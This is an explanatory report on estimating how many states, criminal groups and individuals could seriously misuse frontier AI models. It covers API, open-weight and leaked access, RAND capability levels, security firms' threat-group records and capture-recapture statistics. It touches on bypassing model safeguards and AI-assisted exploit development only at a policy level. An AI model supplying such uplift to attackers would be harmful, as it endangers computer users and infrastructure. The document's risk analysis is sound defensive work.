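# Estimating how many actors could seriously misuse frontier AI models

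## What exactly is being counted?

Estimating how many actors could seriously misuse frontier AI models means measuring a population that nobody can list. The methods come mostly from ecology and public health, where researchers use them to count wild animals or people who inject drugs. Here the population is the states, criminal groups and individuals that could do large-scale harm with an AI model's help. Its size matters for decisions that AI companies and governments already make, such as whether to publish a model and how heavily to guard it. A developer would worry mainly about espionage if only three states could do serious damage with its model, but the terms of public access would matter far more if ten thousand individuals could.

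*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one at least as capable as the best models that existed when its developer built it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

### Routes of access

Most people reach a frontier model through a company's service. The weights stay on computers that the company controls, so it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also give some users more access than others. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) considers a policy under which vetted defenders get an unrestricted model four months before everyone else.

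An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The NTIA, a US government agency, notes that people can run such a model on their own machines or on rented ones, so the developer is less able to monitor what they do. One of its examples is Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

A leaked model is one whose weights have left the developer's control through theft or error. How many actors gain access depends on what happens next. An intelligence service that steals the weights and keeps them adds one actor to those with unrestricted access. If the thief publishes them, the model becomes as widely available as an open-weight release. The nearest precedent, which involved hacking tools, passed through both stages. A group called the Shadow Brokers held exploits (code that takes advantage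 of software flaws) that the US National Security Agency had developed, then published them in April 2017. Within two months, as Halstead and Righetti recount, other actors had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, perhaps the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

### Five choices behind any count

The unit of the count is an actor, which can be a state, a criminal group or a single person. An actor is capable if it could carry out a particular kind of harm within a set time, given a set level of access to a model. Nobody can say how many such actors there are without first specifying the harm, the time, the access and the unit, and whether the count is a stock at one date or a flow over a year.

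The number of actors depends first on the type of harm. Halstead and Righetti study worms that spread by themselves across large numbers of computers and wipe, encrypt or corrupt the data there. They argue that the hard part is developing what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker high privileges from a distance, and works against more than ten million systems. Someone who could do that might still be unable to sabotage a power grid, which takes a much broader set of skills. The number of actors also falls as the threshold for damage rises. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at $1 billion of economic damage, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

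The same authors imagine moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months with an open-weight model that has no safeguards. Fewer would succeed if they had only a weekend or had to use a service that refuses to help.

The choice of unit can change the answer by several orders of magnitude. Halstead and Righetti, for example, count China as one actor rather than counting its state-backed teams separately. Herpig (2026), in *Not Out of Control*, gives a political reason for doing something similar. Tasking is spread across the provinces and contractors do part of the work, but Herpig holds the central government responsible for intrusions whether or not it ordered them, because it built the system, tolerates how it runs and keeps buying what it produces.

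If each organisation counts as one actor, China has at least dozens. In *The Cyberspace Force*, Costello (2025) used recruitment notices and procurement documents to map the military's cyber arm, and found five regional bases and a separate base for offensive operations. His figures for the offices and units under the regional bases (roughly seven in the east, and at least ten, eight, ten and six in the others) add up to about forty. That total excludes the two civilian ministries responsible for state security and policing. It also excludes their suppliers, the security companies and freelance hackers that, according to the FBI (2025), give the government plausible deniability. One such company, i-Soon, at times had more than 100 employees, and the US Justice Department alleges in its indictment that i-Soon worked with at least 43 of the two ministries' bureaus.

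If each person is counted separately, China accounts for tens of thousands of actors or more. Japan's Ministry of Defense put the cyber units of the Strategic Support Force, which China dissolved in 2024, at 175,000 troops, including 30,000 for cyber attacks. RAND says that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied there were more than 175,000 Chinese hackers. These two figures measure different things. Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1* reported that Wray publicly compared the number of Chinese hackers with the FBI's own cyber staff. That ratio would give a total of at least 175,000 if the staff numbered 3,500. The Japanese figure covers military units, and most of their members were not assigned to cyber attacks.

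The right unit to count depends on what the estimate is for. For deterrence or sanctions, it is naturally the state, which can be penalised. A count of separate decisions to attack should include contractors, because some of them, as Herpig notes, break into targets on their own initiative and look for a state buyer afterwards. Staff numbers are a better guide to how much work the state can do at once. Costello finds that centralisation has made it easier for Chinese military units to share exploits and tools, so if one unit stole a model, the others might soon have it. In that case, it would be a mistake to treat forty offices as forty independent chances of theft or misuse.

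Finally, an estimate can count a stock, meaning the actors that exist at one time, or a flow, such as the operations they carry out or the new groups that form over a year. One state counts as one actor in the stock but can carry out many operations. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Suppose that 100 criminal groups exist at any moment and each lasts six months. About 200 new groups then form every year, and a complete register for the year would name 300, three times the stock. An estimate of the stock also needs a date, because models change. Frontier models were weak at developing exploits when Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts between July 2025 and January 2026, but they improved dramatically later in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

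### Operational capacity and actor classes

The capability scale in general use comes from RAND. It has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which describe the skill, money and staff behind a cyber operation. Halstead and Righetti used it to define five actor classes, TA1 to TA5, placing each actor at the highest level it can reach. The staff, time and budget in each row are rough upper limits for one operation.

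| Level | Staff | Time | Budget | Existing resources | Actors who reach this level and no higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | TA1: hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | TA2: individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | TA3: well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
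| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | TA4: some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades | TA5: the most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia |

The OC levels are thresholds along a continuum, and each includes everything below it. They classify operations, so actors need a separate classification. For example, a capable criminal group works at OC2 when it attacks at random and at OC3 when it picks a target and prepares. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RAND's estimate that the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for the few operations they care about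 most.

OC3 also covers insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, who have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already have access to the organisation's sensitive resources. RAND put them there because defending against them costs about as much as defending against the rest of OC3. This grouping makes sense for planning defences but much less for counting attackers, because an employee who could steal from one company is not equivalent to a ten-person team that could attack many. Halstead and Righetti leave insiders out of their examples for TA3.

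They also assume that all actors in a class are equally capable, and their rough class sizes range from about a million hobbyists to about five states. Splitting a state into its parts changes how actors are classed as well as how many there are. China as a state is one TA5 actor, but i-Soon counted separately would belong in a lower class because it could not have staffed an OC5 operation alone.

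### The count as a sum

The likelihood of misuse depends on the model and also, as Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, put it, on the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might misuse it. A count has to keep these apart. For each actor class i, let

- nᵢ be the number of actors in the class,
- aᵢ the share of them with the stated access to the model,
- cᵢ the share of those with access who could do the stated harm with the model in the stated time,
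- wᵢ the share of those capable actors who would be willing to do it.

The number of actors both able and willing is then

N = Σᵢ nᵢ × aᵢ × cᵢ × wᵢ

Each share applies to the actors left from the step before. Suppose a class holds 1,000 actors, an open-weight release gives all of them access, and a quarter of them could then develop an elite exploit, which is the share in Halstead and Righetti's scenario for TA2. That makes 250 capable actors. Now suppose the model is available only through a guarded service and one actor in ten gets past the safeguards, which leaves 100 with access. Those 100 are probably more skilled than the rest, so more than a quarter of them could develop the exploit, and the number of capable actors is between 25 and 100.

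Some of these actors would be capable without the model. Some states, for example, could build a worm without any help. Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do because it has the model. To find how many capable actors the model adds, one replaces cᵢ with the share capable with the model minus the share capable without it.

The first three factors give the number of capable actors, which is also the maximum number who are both able and willing, because wᵢ cannot exceed one. Estimating willingness requires other evidence. Researchers can test what a hacker achieves with a model in three months, but they have no such test for what a government would do in a crisis, and a government can change its mind overnight with no change in its skills. For example, according to Herpig, Chinese operators have held access to foreign power, water and transport systems for years, yet nobody has shown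 that a Chinese campaign aimed at disrupting them. He thinks restraint is likely part of the reason, but adds that some of the access may not be good enough for disruption and that disruption would not yet have served China. This record is therefore not enough to tell whether the missing factor is c or w.

Published figures do not always separate ability from willingness. RAND's feasibility scores for methods of stealing model weights combine the attacker's ability to carry out an attack with its willingness to go ahead given the cost and risk. Halstead and Righetti separate them, but they define willingness as the probability that at least one actor in a class would launch an attack, which depends on how many actors the class contains. If each of n actors is willing with probability w, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ. If w is one in a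 thousand, this chance is about 0.5% for five actors and 63% for a thousand. Halstead and Righetti write in a note that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better.

### Hidden populations and bounds

*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2018) defines a set as hidden if nobody can enumerate its members directly or find its size by a simple query. Its examples include homeless people, trafficking victims, extremists and terrorist plots. For attackers, the definition should also include a motive, so that a hidden population is a group with no complete list of members, whose members have reason not to be found. Observers see a skewed selection of such people, since the careful ones show up less. States fit this definition only in part. Anyone can list the world's governments, but governments have reason to conceal whether they could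 run an OC4 operation.

A lower bound on a hidden population is the easiest figure to defend, because it requires only confirmed members and some assurance that no two are the same actor under different names. For example, the 43 bureaus in the i-Soon indictment are a lower bound on the number of Chinese security bureaus that dealt with hacking contractors. Other bureaus may have used other firms, but this figure can't be used to estimate how many.

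An upper bound needs evidence about actors nobody has seen, usually a limit on something they all need. If an OC3 operation takes ten experienced professionals, the 30,000 attack troops in the Japanese estimate could form at most 3,000 teams, provided that nobody serves in two. The real number of teams is surely far smaller. The limit also depends on the Japanese estimate, which was itself uncertain.

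A best estimate needs a model of how members of the group come to be observed. The standard illustration is the German tank problem, which goes back to a 1943 project at the American embassy in London to infer German military production from serial numbers on captured equipment. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the Allies capture four, the highest numbered 60, so there must be at least 60 tanks. If every tank was equally likely to be captured, the highest number seen will on average fall short of the total. A standard correction, as given by Cheng and colleagues, multiplies the highest number by (n + 1)/n, where n is the number of tanks captured, and subtracts one, which yields 74. This estimate assumes that captures were random, so it would not hold if the Germans kept their newest tanks away from the front, although the minimum of 60 still would.

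## What do records of intrusions count, and what do they miss?

Security companies keep records of the groups behind the intrusions they investigate. These records are the closest thing to a list of capable attackers, and their totals range from about 150 groups to more than 5,000. An entry means that analysts think one operator was behind a set of intrusions. It doesn't prove that the operator is still active or could do large-scale harm with an AI model. The records also leave out any actor that has the ability but has never used it.

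### From an intrusion to a name

Someone has to notice an intrusion before anyone can record it. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for paying clients, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of its 2025 cases. In 34%, an outsider, such as the police or a security company, told them. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, typically with a ransom note.

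Attribution, or deciding who carried out an intrusion, starts from the traces the intruder left, such as malicious software (malware), the addresses of the servers that controlled it, and the commands the intruder typed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published how it gets from such traces to a named group. It begins with a threat cluster, a set of intrusions that seem to share an operator, and usually wants at least two related events before it opens one. In its example, one financial company receives an email with a malicious attachment, another reports an infection with exactly the same file, and a blog post connects the file to a suspected phishing campaign. These events are enough to open a cluster, even though nobody knows who sent the email.

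Unit 42 promotes a cluster to a temporary group when it is confident that a single actor is responsible, normally after at least six months of observation. By then its analysts want traces such as an unusual server configuration, which is more distinctive than a shared file. To give the group a permanent name, they need strong evidence from several sources about the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims. They also consider whether the activity is a false flag, in which an attacker chooses victims to implicate someone else.

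Other companies set different thresholds. Recorded Future opens a cluster once it has enough evidence on two of those four points. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* (2022) says the company often builds a cluster around one feature of a single incident, such as malware that connects to a domain the attacker controls. It labels the cluster UNC, for "uncategorized", plus a number. With more evidence, analysts may merge it into another cluster or promote it to an APT group (for "advanced persistent threat", generally focused on espionage) or a FIN group (financially motivated). Promotion is rare and can be slow. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) reports 204 mergers in 2024 but only two promotions, one of them for APT45, a North Korean group active since at least 2009.

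Analysts sometimes keep clusters separate despite strong similarities. UNC2891 and UNC1945 both used SUN4ME, a toolkit with over a hundred commands, along with other malware that Mandiant had seen nobody else use. Mandiant still kept them separate, largely because their motives seemed to differ. UNC2891 mainly attacked financial organisations in the Asia-Pacific region, while UNC1945 broke into telecoms companies and IT service providers. But one team doing both kinds of work would have left much the same traces. Companies also disagree about whether two names refer to the same group. Some treat UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as a single Chinese group, but Google's analysts do not currently think they are the same.

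Governments eventually make accusations about a few groups. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes two examples. In April 2021 the US and British governments blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which analysts know as APT29, for the SolarWinds compromise, in which intruders reached many organisations through a tampered software update. The United States went further with APT28, indicting five officers of a Russian military intelligence unit in 2018. An indictment identifies people, so it settles more than a company's label can, but it doesn't always separate one group's work from another's. A second Russian unit, which analysts track separately as Sandworm, had helped with some of APT28's operations.

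### What the totals count

Mandiant has the largest total because it counts clusters from the earliest stage. It began tracking 661 new clusters in 2025, which brought the total to more than 5,000. CrowdStrike (2026), another American security company, counts only the adversaries it has named. It was tracking at least 281 in February 2026, after adding 24 during 2025, and more than 290 by August.

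The public catalogues rely on what companies and governments choose to publish. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) compared two of them in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*. They found 152 groups in the April 2024 edition of ATT&CK and 800 in Malpedia, which indexes almost 17 times as many reports as ATT&CK. All but seven of the ATT&CK groups were also in Malpedia.

*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) gives another figure, 603 groups, drawn from three public lists of attackers with 1,684 entries between them. Removing duplicates left 884 groups, and the researchers then dropped 281 that had little information beyond a name. They separately analysed 1,509 public reports on attacks, dated 2014 to 2023, in which a language model found only 446 named actors. The model missed about a fifth of the actors in a sample that the researchers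 checked by hand, so the reports probably name somewhat more.

| List | Date | Groups | What counts as an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all clusters | End of 2025 | More than 5,000 | Any activity that analysts cannot confidently link to an existing group, plus the named groups |
| Malpedia, in Saha and colleagues | February 2025 | 800 | A group in public reports, mostly state-backed |
| Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues | Published 2025 | 603 | A group on any of three public lists, with some detail beyond its name |
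| CrowdStrike | August 2026 | More than 290 | An adversary that the company has named |
| ATT&CK, in Saha and colleagues | April 2024 | 152 | A group that MITRE has selected from public reports |
| Mandiant, APT and FIN groups only | End of 2024 | 57 | A cluster that analysts have promoted |

The widest gap is between counts from one company. At the end of 2024, Mandiant was tracking more than 4,500 groups, of which 44 were APT groups and 13 were FIN groups. A count of the groups Mandiant tracks could therefore vary by a factor of about 80, depending on how much evidence the person counting requires before calling something a group.

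Analysts with the same evidence can draw a group's boundaries differently. MITRE notes that some researchers put all North Korean state hacking under one name, Lazarus Group. In 2025, Mandiant encountered six North Korean groups that sought only money. Yet it had put most of the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities into a single cluster, UNC5267, although they worked at many different companies. MITRE lists Akira as a group, while Mandiant treats it as a brand of ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's data for payment) and tracks several clusters that use it. Some of these are affiliates, who carry out attacks with tools rented from the ransomware's operators.

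The totals also grow over time. Mandiant's *By The Numbers* (2023) reported over 3,500 groups for 2022, when the company added 912. It has added fewer in each year since, but the total has kept rising because Mandiant reports removing clusters when it merges them, not when they become inactive. ATT&CK has no column showing whether a group is still active. It still lists APT1, which it attributes to a bureau of the Chinese military's General Staff Department, although China abolished that department in 2016. The bureau's hackers may well have continued working elsewhere, in which case they could be listed twice.

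### How much of it is new?

Most of the groups that Mandiant's investigators encounter in a year are new to the company. In 2025 they encountered 288 groups, of which 205 (71%) were newly tracked, so Mandiant's list from the end of 2024 would have covered less than a third of them. In 2024, 233 of 302 groups were newly tracked. The 2025 investigations also found 224 malware families, which are sets of programs that share enough code for analysts to treat them as the same thing. Mandiant had begun tracking 126 of these families (56%) that same year, up from 40% in 2024.

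Analysts assign a new UNC label when they cannot confidently connect activity to a group they already know, so new labels don't show that most attackers are newcomers. For example, companies first tracked the SolarWinds intruders under new names such as UNC2452, NOBELIUM and Dark Halo. MITRE now lists all three as names for APT29, which has operated since at least 2008.

It's hard to say how many of the other clusters are old groups under new labels. Security Affairs reported that by 2020 Mandiant had tracked more than 2,400 groups since its launch and had combined or eliminated about 500 of them, or roughly a fifth. The real share of duplicates is probably higher, because analysts can merge two clusters only after they find the link between them.

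The malware figures are firmer in one respect, because they are based on comparing code. But an established group can write or buy new malware, so a new family isn't evidence of a new group. The figures also leave out intrusions that use no malware. According to CrowdStrike, 82% of its detections in 2025 involved none, because intruders used stolen passwords and the victim's own software instead.

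### Whose intrusions come to light

Mandiant's figures describe its clients. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) illustrates this with the 2024 data, in which finance made up 17.4% of investigations and healthcare only 9.3%. Banks can better afford Mandiant than hospitals can, so the difference is little evidence of which of them attackers prefer. A group that attacks only small clinics might never appear in Mandiant's data.

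Mandiant also withholds the number of investigations, though it publishes the hours spent on them (more than 500,000 in 2025). Stuart McKenzie, one of its managing directors, told SecurityWeek that incidents are hard to count because a single investigation can turn up several attackers. That is reasonable, but without the number of investigations it is harder to estimate how many groups they missed. If 288 groups came out of 300 investigations, another 300 would probably have found many more, but if they came out of 3,000, the investigators may have been finding the same groups repeatedly.

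Public reports have a different slant. Fifteen publishers, led by security companies such as Kaspersky and Trend Micro, produced about half of the 1,509 reports that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues collected. More than a quarter of the reports had no named attacker, and the ten most active groups accounted for 22% of the campaigns. The number of reports fell from 207 for 2020 to 74 for 2023, but the researchers suspect that recent coverage is incomplete. The fall is therefore poor evidence that there were fewer attacks. They argue that their three collections are still broad enough to be representative, though they accept that there may be gaps and selection biases.

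The biggest gap may be in operations by Western states. The reports cover victims in 154 countries but attackers from only 23. They include 62 Chinese campaigns against the United States but only two American campaigns against China. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues interpret this as an imbalance in attacks, but it could also be an imbalance in what companies detect and publish. The reports attribute 232 campaigns to China over the decade, about as many as the 231 operations that RAND cites for US spy agencies in 2011 alone. Operations and campaigns are different units, but American activity is unlikely to have been as small a fraction of China's as the reports imply.

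Reluctance to accuse governments could explain some of this gap. Infosecurity Europe reports that some security companies refuse to link attackers to particular states, while others do so publicly to shame them. Unit 42 cites possible retaliation by an attacker as one reason for caution. Neither source shows that Western companies deliberately spare Western governments. A simpler explanation is that an American company has few customers among the targets of American spies. The longest campaign in the data, Project Sauron, had a suspected US-based operator and ran for almost five years against targets in Russia, Iran, Rwanda and Italy.

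Records also leave out some groups because they stay hidden. Ransomware attackers need their victims to know about them, while spies try to avoid notice. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. The median time to detect an intruder was 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the typical spy probably stays hidden for longer than 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, and financially motivated groups made up 41%, but the true share of espionage groups is probably higher.

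Intruders who stay hidden long enough can outlast the evidence that would identify them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes groups that install malware called BRICKSTORM on network devices, which have little storage and can't run the usual security software. Some stayed for nearly 400 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90, so investigators can see less than a quarter of the stay and nothing of how it began. If they can't match the intruder to a known group, they have to open a new cluster, so stealth can add false groups to a list as well as keep real ones off it.

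### One group or several?

Public reports don't show a distinctive way of working for most groups, which makes duplicates harder to rule out. Saha and colleagues studied the 807 groups that remained after they combined ATT&CK and Malpedia, looking for techniques, software and software flaws that public reports connect with only one group. They excluded general-purpose tools because anyone can get them. Only 291 groups (36%) had at least one distinctive behaviour.

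Missing information explains much of that result. The researchers had no recorded behaviour for 389 of the 807 groups. Of the other 418, 291 (70%) had a distinctive behaviour. Public records are therefore too thin to tell most groups apart, which does not mean that most groups behave alike. Some behaviours also look distinctive only because the records are incomplete. APT28 was the only group in ATT&CK with a particular entry for knocking networks offline, a common form of attack that others have surely used. Companies also have private evidence, such as server records, that could separate groups with similar methods.

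Without reliable signatures, anyone who combines lists has to match groups by name. ATT&CK gives 15 other names for APT28, including Fancy Bear, Sofacy and Forest Blizzard. MITRE warns that the groups behind such names may only partly overlap, because each company defines a group by the intrusions it has seen. Saha and colleagues merged any two entries that shared a name or alias. This rule can merge groups that overlap only slightly, and it leaves duplicates when nobody has recorded that two names refer to the same group. Both errors affect estimates of how many groups are missing from every list, because those estimates depend on how much the lists overlap.

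The companies have begun to reconcile their names for the same groups. In June 2025, Microsoft announced a joint effort that also involved CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant (*The Adversary's Taxonomy*, 2025). In July 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group merged two naming systems that Google had been using side by side, one from Mandiant and one from Google's own Threat Analysis Group (*Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). The merger gave APT28, which the Threat Analysis Group had called FROZENLAKE, another name, LAKE RELIC.

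Google keeps the old names searchable and linked to other companies' names, which should make duplicates among the best-known groups easier to find. But it warns that groups tracked by different companies can rarely be compared directly, because no two companies see the same intrusions. It has started with several dozen of the most active groups and will keep using UNC numbers for clusters in the early stages of investigation. Those clusters make up most of Mandiant's total and are the most likely to contain duplicates.

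## How does capture-recapture estimate what no list contains?

The overlap between two incomplete lists of a population can indicate how many members are on neither, because nearly complete lists overlap more than patchy ones. If two companies independently listed threat groups and almost all of the names matched, few groups would probably remain to be found. If hardly any matched, each company would probably have seen only a small share of the groups.

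Capture-recapture turns this reasoning into a number. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. According to *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture-Recapture Experiments* (Rivest and Yauck, 2023), Petersen published a probability model for this in 1889, but Dahl (1917) and Lincoln (1930) were the first to propose the estimator now named after him. For people or hacking groups, appearing on a list serves as the mark.

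### Two lists

Suppose the first list names 150 groups, the second names 200, and 100 groups are on both. The first list then contains half of the groups on the second. If the second list is a fair sample of the population, the first should also contain about half of the population, so there should be about 300 groups in total.

In symbols, let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the lists, m the number of names in common and N the size of the population. Setting m/n₂ equal to n₁/N and solving for N gives

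N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 150 × 200 / 100 = 300

| | On list two | Not on list two |
|---|---|---|
| **On list one** | 100 | 50 |
| **Not on list one** | 100 | ? |

Together, the lists name 250 different groups, so about 50 are on neither. Multiplying the numbers of groups unique to each list and dividing by the number on both gives the same answer: 50 × 100 / 100 = 50.

The formula tends to give slightly too high a number, because the overlap is in the denominator. If chance had reduced the overlap from 100 to 90, the estimate would have risen by 33, but an overlap of 110 would have lowered it by only 27. Cheng and colleagues give a correction by Chapman that removes most of this bias:

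N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula gives 299.5 for the lists above, almost the same as the simple formula. The choice of formula matters much more for short lists. With lists of five and four names that share only one, the simple formula gives 20 and Chapman's gives 14. If the lists share no names, the simple formula gives no estimate, while Chapman's gives an unreliable one.

The usual 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of n₁ × n₂ × (the number on list one only) × (the number on list two only) / m³. Here that is about 12, so the interval runs from 276 to 324. Symmetrical intervals perform poorly when the overlap is small, because the estimate is more likely to be far too high than far too low. Rivest and Yauck give an alternative based on the logarithm of the number missing, which extends further upwards.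 Here it runs from 281 to 331.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the overlap. In one of Rivest and Yauck's examples, researchers caught 500 ants from a colony in one sample and 149 in another, with only seven in both. They had seen 642 different ants, but the alternative interval runs from 5,116 to 20,291.

### What the formula assumes

These intervals cover only the chance variation in which members appear on each list. They don't include error from wrong assumptions behind the formula, which can be much larger.

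The population must be closed, meaning that nobody joins or leaves while the lists are compiled. Suppose 300 groups exist at any one time, but half of them disband and new ones replace them between the first list and the second. Only 75 of the 150 groups on list one would still exist, and about 50 of them would appear on list two. The formula would then give 600, twice the number of groups active at either time and more than the 450 that existed at some point. *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) shows that including a list that records members as they leave, such as a death register, also makes the estimate too high. A list of criminal groups that the police had shut down would probably have the same effect.

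Matching must also be perfect. If 20 of the 100 shared groups have a different name on each list and analysts fail to match them, they will count an overlap of 80 and estimate 375 groups. This is an obvious concern for threat groups, which often have several names.

The other two assumptions are that the lists are independent, so that being on one does not change a group's chance of being on the other, and that every group has the same chance of being listed. Independence can fail because the people who compile the lists influence each other. If one company publishes a report on a group and a second company then goes looking for it, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If the second company instead skips groups that the first has already covered, the estimate will be too high.

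Unequal chances of being listed can make the lists dependent even when the companies never communicate. Suppose there are 400 groups, of which 100 are noisy and have a 90% chance of appearing on each list, while 300 are secretive and have a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 120 groups, 90 noisy and 30 secretive. About 84 groups would be on both lists, and 81 of those would be noisy. The formula would give 120 × 120 / 84, or about 171 groups, less than half the true number.

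If analysts could tell noisy groups from secretive ones, they could estimate each type separately and get the correct answers, 100 and 300. Researchers do this with known characteristics such as age or region. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) develops a version for deaths in the Gaza conflict that can be used when records are incomplete. But such adjustments can't remove differences that nobody has recorded. The method would also work if one of the two lists were a random sample, however skewed the other was, but nobody draws random samples of hidden attackers.

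### How much dependence matters

The size of the error depends on the odds ratio between the lists. In the example with 150 and 200 names, the groups on list two have odds of 100 to 100 of being on list one. For groups that are not on list two, the odds are 50 to the unknown number on neither list. The odds ratio is the first of these divided by the second. If the lists are independent, it equals 1 and 50 groups are missing. More generally,

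number missing = odds ratio × 50 × 100 / 100

An odds ratio of 4 therefore raises the number of missing groups from 50 to 200, and the total from 300 to 450. At that ratio, two-thirds of the groups on list one are also on list two (100 of 150), compared with one-third of the groups not on list one (100 of 300). Noisy and secretive groups could easily differ by that much.

The counts can't show whether the population is 300 or 450, because both populations would be expected to produce the same 100, 50 and 100. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, show that every feasible degree of dependence fits two-list data equally well. The confidence interval of 281 to 331 is far below 450, and longer lists would narrow it without moving it towards the true number.

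An analyst can still report how the estimate changes with the assumed odds ratio. In this example, a ratio of one-half gives 275 groups, 2 gives 350, and 10 gives 750. The analyst can then judge which of these ratios is plausible, given what is known about how the lists were made.

### Three lists or more

A third list can reveal some of the dependence between the first two. Suppose the true total is 450 and a third company has found 180 of these groups, which break down as follows.

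| | On lists one and two | On list one only | On list two only | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On list three** | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| **Not on list three** | 60 | 30 | 60 | ? |

The top row is complete, so analysts can calculate the odds ratio between lists one and two for the groups on list three. It is 40 × 80 / (20 × 40), or 4. If the same ratio holds for groups that are not on list three, then 120 groups are on none of the lists. Adding the 330 listed groups gives the correct total of 450.

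Log-linear models extend this calculation to any number of lists. They express the logarithm of the expected count in each cell of the table as a sum of terms. For three lists,

log(expected count) = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + γ₁₂X₁X₂ + γ₁₃X₁X₃ + γ₂₃X₂X₃ + δX₁X₂X₃

where each X is 1 for groups on that list and 0 for the rest. The β terms reflect how long each list is, and the γ terms allow each pair of lists to be dependent. The last term, δ, is the highest-order interaction, which lets the dependence between two lists vary according to whether a group is on the third. The expected number of groups on no list is e raised to the power α, because all the other terms are then zero.

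The model has eight terms but only seven observed counts to estimate them from. Researchers normally set δ, the highest-order interaction, to zero, which assumes that the odds ratio of 4 applies in both rows of the table. If the ratio in the bottom row were really 8, there would be 240 unlisted groups and 570 in total, with the same observed counts. With two lists, the highest-order interaction is the dependence between them, so setting it to zero means assuming independence.

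Adding a fourth list would let analysts estimate the three-way interaction, but they would then have to assume something about the four-way one. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that this makes the assumption harder to judge. An expert might have a view on whether two lists are independent, but few people would have one on whether certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, which is the assumption with four lists.

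Researchers usually fit several models that leave out different interactions, then choose one using a score such as Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. Three lists allow eight standard models, and four allow 113. Researchers can use the scores to check whether a simpler model fits the observed counts, but Zhang and colleagues argue that people wrongly treat them as evidence about the missing count too. They examined simulated three-list data with a true total of 200,000, and no log-linear model gave an estimate between 310,000 and 860,000. Every total in that gap fitted the data equally well, so the gap came from the models. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

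Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use data on civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999 to show how much the choice of assumption can matter. Four lists, three from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations, documented 4,400 deaths. The usual assumption of no highest-order interaction gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. They prefer to assume only that two of the interview lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent, which gives 9,691 deaths, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308.

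The wider interval contains all of the narrower one, so chance could account for some of the difference. But the authors based their choice on information from outside the data. The two organisations worked in similar areas, and neither made an overt effort to include or exclude people the other had interviewed. However, Human Rights Watch chose where to work partly based on reports of abuses, which might have made the lists positively dependent. When the authors allowed for an odds ratio of about 1.4, their estimate rose to 12,942.

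They conclude that if no assumption is justified for a dataset, researchers should not publish an estimate from it. That is a fair objection to publishing a single number, but it seems too strict where a decision has to be made anyway, since a range of estimates with their assumptions stated would still be more useful than nothing.

### One list with repeat sightings

Some populations have only one list, but it records how often each member appeared. Suppose a company has seen 150 groups, 60 of them once, 30 twice and the other 60 more often. If many groups have appeared only once, there are probably many others that could have appeared but didn't.

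*Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) turned this into a lower bound. S is the number of different groups seen, f₁ the number seen once, f₂ the number seen twice and f₀ the unknown number never seen. If each group has its own average number of sightings, λ, and sightings are independent, the Poisson distribution, a standard model for such counts, gives probabilities of e^(−λ) for no sightings, λe^(−λ) for one and λ²e^(−λ)/2 for two.

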